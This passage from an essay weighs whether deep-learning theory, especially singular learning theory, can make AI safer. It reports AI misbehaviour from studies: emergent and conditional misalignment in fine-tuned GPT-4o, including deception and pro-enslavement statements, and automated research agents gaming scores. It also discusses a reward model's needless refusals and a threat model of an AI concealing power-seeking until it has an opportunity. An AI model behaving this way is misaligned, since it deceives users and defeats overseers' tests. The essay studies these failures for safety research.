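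Their second experiment tested the free energy argument more directly. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, but left out sequences such as "))((" that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could then fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Accuracy on the omitted sequences showed which rule it had learned. The researchers looked for training examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other, added similar examples, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

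| Training data | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" examples | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" examples | 0.497 |

All 100 models in the "almost nested" group learned to count, as predicted. The "almost equal" examples also pushed the models in the intended direction. They were meant to do so by raising λ for counting, but instead they lowered λ for both rules, with a larger drop for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a calculation based on small changes.

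The largest test so far is *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026), written at Resolution, which Timaeus has joined. The team worked on reward models, which score possible answers when developers train a chatbot and tend to favour long, heavily formatted ones. They calculated weights for 74,508 training comparisons and retrained a 9-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer did. Overall accuracy barely changed.

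Patterning gained 14.2 points on the hard questions, while a rival method, SteerRM, gained 13.2 points with a different reward model. SteerRM needs no retraining, whereas calculating the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips. Patterning did much better than a cruder scheme that weighted examples only by length. Reusing patterning's example weights gave a gain of 13.6 points on a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, but only 2.8 points on a Llama model.

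The weights also helped explain a side effect, a 44-point drop in accuracy on one set of safety questions where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a needless refusal. The team traced much of the drop to 2,112 comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring these comparisons to their normal weight removed about two thirds of the drop. This is evidence that the weights reflect how the comparisons affect the model's behavior, although the team measured the main improvement on the same benchmark it had used to define the target.

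### A comparison with ordinary curvature

λ is supposed to capture more than curvature does. In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. They first identified a circuit for matching brackets by intervening on the network, without using SLT. Then they measured the geometry around all 144 of its attention heads and other components at 154 points in training.

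At the end of training, the ranking of components by estimated λ correlated at 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of deleting them. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. The researchers also calculated the Fisher information, a measure of ordinary curvature that describes how sharply predictions change in each direction. As long as the samples stayed where the network's predictions were nearly unchanged, curvature accounted for almost all of the λ estimate. At one representative setting, the next correction was 0.03% of the total. The usual sampler left this region by moving weights by several times their typical size, so its estimates partly described networks that behave differently from the trained one.

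Ji and colleagues studied only one model and one artificial task. Their finding is compatible with that of Hoogland and colleagues, because the latter compared λ with a few summary statistics of curvature, not its full spectrum. Still, the finding gives anyone who uses λ on a large model a good reason to calculate the curvature too.

### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

Some readers have taken SLT to explain why neural networks generalise: Bayesian learning favours a low λ, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions generalise. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, rejects the second step. Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters:

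f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Given the single data point (1, 1), the simplest solution is f(x) = 1. Skalse argues that f(x) = x⁴ has a lower λ because it leaves the longer products unused, so their parameters can vary more freely. The model would then be biased toward the more complicated function.

The example needs a correction. With enough data to fix all five coefficients, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so both functions have λ = 5/2. Only the multiplicity differs (11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant), which still favours x⁴, but by just 4 log log n. The argument works for λ if you write a coefficient as a cube, θ³. Near zero, that coefficient contributes θ⁶ to the loss, which adds only 1/6 to λ, so the model is biased towards functions that leave it out, even when the alternative is simpler. Daniel Murfet, one of SLT's main developers,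 was unsure which solution in Skalse's example had the lower λ but agreed that someone could build such a model.

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the data, the prior and the way parameters map to predictions, so a strangely built model should have strange inductive biases, and SLT describes them correctly. He also pointed to Watanabe's result that a Bayesian learner's expected generalisation error approaches λ/n, where n is the number of examples. If λ is 50 and n is 10,000, that is 0.005. Forré conceded that people seldom train networks in a properly Bayesian way and often care about different questions, such as what happens with limited data.

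Skalse replied that such a guarantee is useful only if the learner's built-in preferences suit the real world. Skalse argued that real networks probably favour simple functions, but that this bias then explains why they generalise, and SLT adds little. Defenders of SLT have suggested how the theory and the bias might be connected. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and a network with four is learning it. Many parameter settings let the spare neuron share another neuron's role or contribute nothing, so λ is low. If the data required all four neurons, that freedom would disappear. Skalse accepted that simpler functions probably have more freedom of this kind in neural networks, but not in every model.

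Skalse is right that the theorem does not establish the link by itself, and that someone has to show the link holds for the architectures people use. Skalse also thought SLT might explain sudden changes during training well, which is closer to what Timaeus has studied.

### Are real networks near the theory's limit?

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the Bayesian picture but doubts that SLT's exact formulas apply to realistic networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he points out that the formulas hold when the number of examples goes to infinity while the number of parameters stays fixed. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and realistic networks have a great many parameters.

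The formulas also require an exact singularity. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w². For most purposes it behaves like w⁴, with λ = 1/4. But once ε is well below a millionth, the small quadratic term dominates and λ is 1/2. Vaintrob expects imperfections like this throughout real networks, so the true limit would be close to that of a regular model and would have little bearing on observed behaviour.

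Vaintrob acknowledges that worst-case arguments are often too pessimistic, so he gives two cases where he thinks the predictions fail. The first is modular addition, where mean-field theory predicts, and experiments confirm, that each neuron's weights are in effect drawn at random from a common distribution. The main term in the free energy is then the sum of contributions from every neuron, rather than a contribution from one singular point, and its coefficient is not rational, although SLT requires it to be.

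The second case is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT makes a clear prediction if the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are either zero or well above zero. In trained networks the kth singular value falls roughly as k^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5, so no gap separates the important values from the negligible ones. According to Vaintrob, SLT then gets even the form of the power law wrong. He leaves out much of the mathematics, so this claim is harder to check than the first.

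The Pythia-1B measurements fit his criticism. If a definite λ described the region around the trained network, the estimate should level off as the sampler favors low loss more strongly. In the curvature calculation of Ji and colleagues, the estimate kept rising because the spectrum had no gap.

Vaintrob still admires much of the experimental work, including that of Baker and colleagues. He would call the λ estimate a heat capacity and treat it, like susceptibility, as a general thermodynamic quantity that can be informative whether or not a singularity controls it. On this reading, most of the experiments above keep their value but are not evidence for SLT's distinctive predictions. Skalse made a similar complaint about infinite data, and Murfet replied that only experiments can show where the formulas work. He said they had worked surprisingly well with little data in small models, but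 he considered their usefulness for large language models an open question.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Gradient descent follows one path through the parameters, whereas a Bayesian learner weighs all possible solutions. Skalse thinks this difference matters little, because experiments suggest that gradient descent finds roughly the functions a Bayesian learner would favour. Murfet considers it more serious. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between gradient descent and Bayesian learning "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and offer their retraining experiments as further evidence for it.

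Researchers usually get around the problem by treating the neighbourhood of a trained network as a small Bayesian model of its own, regardless of how training arrived there, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explains. This makes the measurements possible, but *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility describes how this local model responds, not what the network does when training actually continues. Patterning does test this, because the researchers retrain the network and look at the result. In the reward-model study, the changes to the data were far larger than the theory covers, and Wang and colleagues say that the evidence that the calculated direction remained useful comes from experiment, not from the theory.

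## Would such theories make AI safer?

Researchers who think such theories would make AI safer start from the limits of testing. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that holds 100 million conversations a day would fail 30,000 times a day. This also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which nobody can check for situations that haven't arisen yet.

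### Same test results, different behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network's safety depends on the algorithm it has learned, which test results may not reveal. Two networks can give the same answers on every training example but compute them differently, and then behave differently on new inputs. The bracket-matching transformers described earlier are a small example, since some checked the nesting and others only counted brackets.

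Most alignment methods work by changing the training data. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, or train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, and hope it learns the rule they intended. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a theory that connects the data to the structures that form inside the network, and those structures to its behaviour in new situations.

Singular learning theory gives them a specific reason to worry. Suppose the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss, but a misaligned shortcut is simpler and nearly as accurate. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the shortcut as long as

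n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

In the earlier example, where the two differences were 5 and 0.01, the learner switched away from the shortcut at about 4,170 examples. If the shortcut fails so rarely that the difference in loss is only 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the learner prefers it until about 670,000 examples. So the shortcuts that fail most rarely last longest, and testers are least likely to catch them.

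This is a proof of concept, and it assumes that ordinary training behaves like Bayesian learning. Liam Carroll and co-authors did find a similar sequence in small transformers, which first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one. But in their case the simple solution generalised while the complex one memorised its training tasks, so a preference for simplicity can also help.

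Language models sometimes learn a broader lesson than their developers' data required. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then acted deceptively, gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. Experts whom the team consulted before publishing had not expected this. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and co-authors (2026) found that a model can also learn a narrow version of the bad behaviour if researchers add a suitable term to the loss, but the general version reaches a lower loss and is more robust to disturbance. This result is experimental and doesn't depend on SLT, but SLT is meant to describe this kind of competition between solutions.

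### The steam-engine comparison

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI today with the steam engine, which engineers improved by tinkering long before anyone understood heat. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and called for longer-term research. Thermodynamics followed some decades later. Hoogland compares guardrails to safety valves, tests for dangerous capabilities to pressure tests, and scaling laws to the early gas laws.

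The story also supports people who doubt that theory is necessary. The committee's practical remedies needed no thermodynamics, and engineers could learn from each burst boiler. Theory becomes essential if some failures would do too much harm for engineers to learn by trial and error. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a better example of this, nuclear reactors, which they say nobody could operate safely without nuclear physics.

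### Renormalisation and worst-case guarantees

Explaining a large network in terms of a few thousand features leaves out some detail. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose determining when that detail can be safely ignored by using renormalisation, a method from physics for describing a system at progressively coarser scales.

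In a long row of magnets, each tends to point the same way as its neighbours, with a correlation of, say, 0.9. If you average over every second magnet, the correlation between neighbours in the remaining row is 0.9², or 0.81. After five rounds it is 0.9^32, or about 0.03. At that scale the magnets are almost independent, and you can calculate the error from treating them as independent. Physicists call an interaction irrelevant if it shrinks like this as they zoom out, and relevant if it grows.

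Greenspan and colleagues think neural networks have scales of their own. A diffusion image generator, for instance, which learns to remove noise from pictures step by step, settles the overall composition before the textures. Interpretability tools have scales too. A small sparse autoencoder may find one "scientist" feature, and a larger one may split it into separate features for Einstein and Turing. The researchers want to match the tool's resolution to the network's, and to develop "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" for when finer details no longer matter.

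The proposal is a research agenda, so the guarantees in its title are still a goal. It doesn't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. In the row of magnets, it is obvious which ones are neighbours, but in a language model "near" could refer to positions in the text, similarity of meaning or similarity of internal activations. A poor choice could make the simplified description harder to understand than the original. A worst-case guarantee would also have to cover inputs that someone chose because details that the simplified description leaves out matter for them.

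### Resolution's bet on theory

In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded a non-profit called Resolution. Its founders include Daniel Murfet of Timaeus and Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they want to find reasons to be confident that the system will be safe. They think AI companies' experiments are unlikely to provide that confidence. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

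The founders are pursuing two kinds of reason to believe an AI system is safe. One is a better understanding of deep learning, which might let researchers use the training data and procedure to rule out some outcomes. The other is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level with enough training and data. They plan to prove this under simplifying assumptions, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They say that all their bets could fail.

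Resolution has since received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The money will pay for researchers, AI systems that help with the reasoning, and small and medium-sized experiments. According to the founders, no other large alignment organisation focuses on theory, so the grant will let Resolution test the approach on a scale earlier groups could not afford.

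### Can a theory of averages deal with rare, goal-directed behaviour?

One of the most serious dangers is an AI system that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to gain power. Accurately forecasting an AI system's average loss would not help detect such a system.

Simon and colleagues accept that their theory is too low-level to describe such behaviour directly. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They see learning mechanics as the furthest from psychology and expect interpretability to connect the two.

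Theory could help by checking interpretability researchers' assumptions. They often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, that a circuit occupies only part of the network, and that each feature matters for only a few inputs. Suppose an auditor searches a model for signs of deception and finds none. This is reassuring only if the model would represent deception in the form the auditor was looking for. A theory of training might show when that is likely.

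Resolution's founders similarly concede that SLT might supply the "knobs", meaning when to intervene in training, but not the "settings", meaning what behaviour to aim for. They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Debate fails if training never leads the systems to argue honestly, even if honesty is the best strategy in theory. Learning theory might help predict whether training will do this.

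A theory that has made good predictions could still fail when it matters most. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails badly near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. An AI system that could really take power would be in a situation that no laboratory test had fully reproduced, and the theory would have to work there on the first attempt. Methods found by trial and error have the same problem, and they usually give even less indication of where they will stop working.

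### Will theory arrive in time?

Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive in the next few years. Simon and colleagues expect progress on their list of open problems to take about a decade, and they point out that major sciences have usually taken several decades. On those estimates, a complete theory would come too late.

Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are already useful. Developers use scaling laws and µP to plan large models that nobody fully understands. Researchers also use approximations based on the neural tangent kernel to estimate which training examples influenced a model's output. This last use is the most relevant to safety because it might help trace bad behaviour to the training examples that caused it.

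Resolution is also counting on AI systems to speed up the work. When it launched, its founders pointed to the recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as a sign of what AI could do in mathematics. AI systems have settled much harder problems since. The founders think theory is well suited to automation because researchers can check an idea with both proofs and experiments. But they also think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and at launch they thought AI systems still lacked the best human researchers' judgement about what to prove.

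Irving and another founder, Jacob Pfau, helped to write *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a detailed warning about plans of this kind. The paper argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if none of them intended to deceive anyone. Alignment research involves many judgements that people make badly, such as how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about behaviour elsewhere. If developers train these systems to win human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss.

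The errors may also be correlated. Suppose you start with even odds that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten papers all report reassuring results. A safe model would always produce such results, and a dangerous one would do so half the time. If the papers are independent, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, in which case a dangerous model would pass every test, the probability is about 9%, even though every reported measurement is correct.

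A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether the assumptions fit a real network. Bowkis and colleagues list learning theory among the possible ways to predict whether an AI system trained on tasks people can check will do well on tasks they can't. The plan to have AI systems develop the theory is therefore partly circular, because researchers may need the theory to know when to trust those systems. Starting with results that people can check independently would reduce this problem but not remove it. According to Simon and colleagues, people also have a reason to keep working on theory themselves, because human overseers will need an account of deep learning that they can understand.

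Future AI systems may also differ from the ones theorists are studying. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues for betting that they will still be neural networks. Trial and error depends on the details of today's models, while an older research programme called agent foundations assumes so little about future systems that it has made slow progress. A theory of neural networks falls between the two in how much it assumes. It could also help assess specific fears, such as the fear that a compact "core of intelligence" will appear suddenly late in training. This is unlikely if networks learn the most useful skills first, as Michaud and colleagues proposed, because the network would have learned such a core early. A commenter objected that an aligned neural network might design a completely different kind of successor, which the theory would not cover.

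### Would theory speed up AI more than it makes AI safe?

In an online discussion of an agenda for the science of deep learning, one commenter called the field one of the least impactful that people interested in alignment could choose, and invited counterarguments. The commenter wrote that many academics already study why deep learning works and haven't settled the question, and that companies want the answer too, so the work isn't neglected. The commenter also argued that a discovery about training could easily make models more capable. For example, a researcher might find that only certain parts of a component matter, remove the rest and use the savings to train a larger model.

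The agenda's author was less sceptical about the field's prospects but agreed that some of the work could advance capabilities and called for caution. Another participant replied that few people bother to understand the models gradient descent produces because it works so well, and that this leaves easy discoveries for safety researchers.

*AI as a science* makes a stronger version of the objection. It argues that a trained network is probably full of inefficient and badly organised computation. Someone who understood the network well enough to redirect it would first notice many ways to make it work better, so capabilities would improve before alignment did. But the essay also calls the prospects for aligning AI without a science of artificial minds "quite dim". The objection is therefore about which discoveries come first and who gets to use them. On this view, a theory would help only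 if governments or companies could hold back more powerful systems while researchers worked out how to control them.

The record so far partly supports the objection. µP and scaling laws are the theory's clearest practical successes, and both help companies train larger models for less money. Hoogland also says that alignment techniques are ordinary deep learning techniques with different data, so a better understanding of data would help with either alignment or capabilities. But when Wang and colleagues used patterning to reduce a reward model's preference for elaborate answers, its overall accuracy barely changed. The effect on safety depends on what researchers choose to study and publish. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking for results that others could misuse.

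### Are experiments enough?

The best evidence that alignment can progress without a theory comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and checked its benchmark scores. They kept trying for up to 48 hours.

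The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, if training raises a model's score from 60% to 90%, the method has closed 75% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

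In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and 50 attempts, its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

The agents mostly used ordinary engineering. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on better answers it had produced itself, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer over another. This is strong evidence that developers can reduce a known, measurable failure without a physics-like theory.

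It is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check, and they did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. Their monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, but more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

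A model can also pass a benchmark while still being misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. On the standard questions, the repaired model gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time. When the prompt resembled the original coding data, the misalignment returned on two of the eight questions, although most answers were still acceptable.

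Checking the training data may not be enough either, because data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned if no single example looks harmful. A theory of how data shape a network would be valuable here. Wang and colleagues' calculations helped trace a reward model's side effect to particular training comparisons, but a benchmark had already revealed it. Someone who uses their method must first choose a behaviour to examine, so it can't yet replace the search for unexpected failures.
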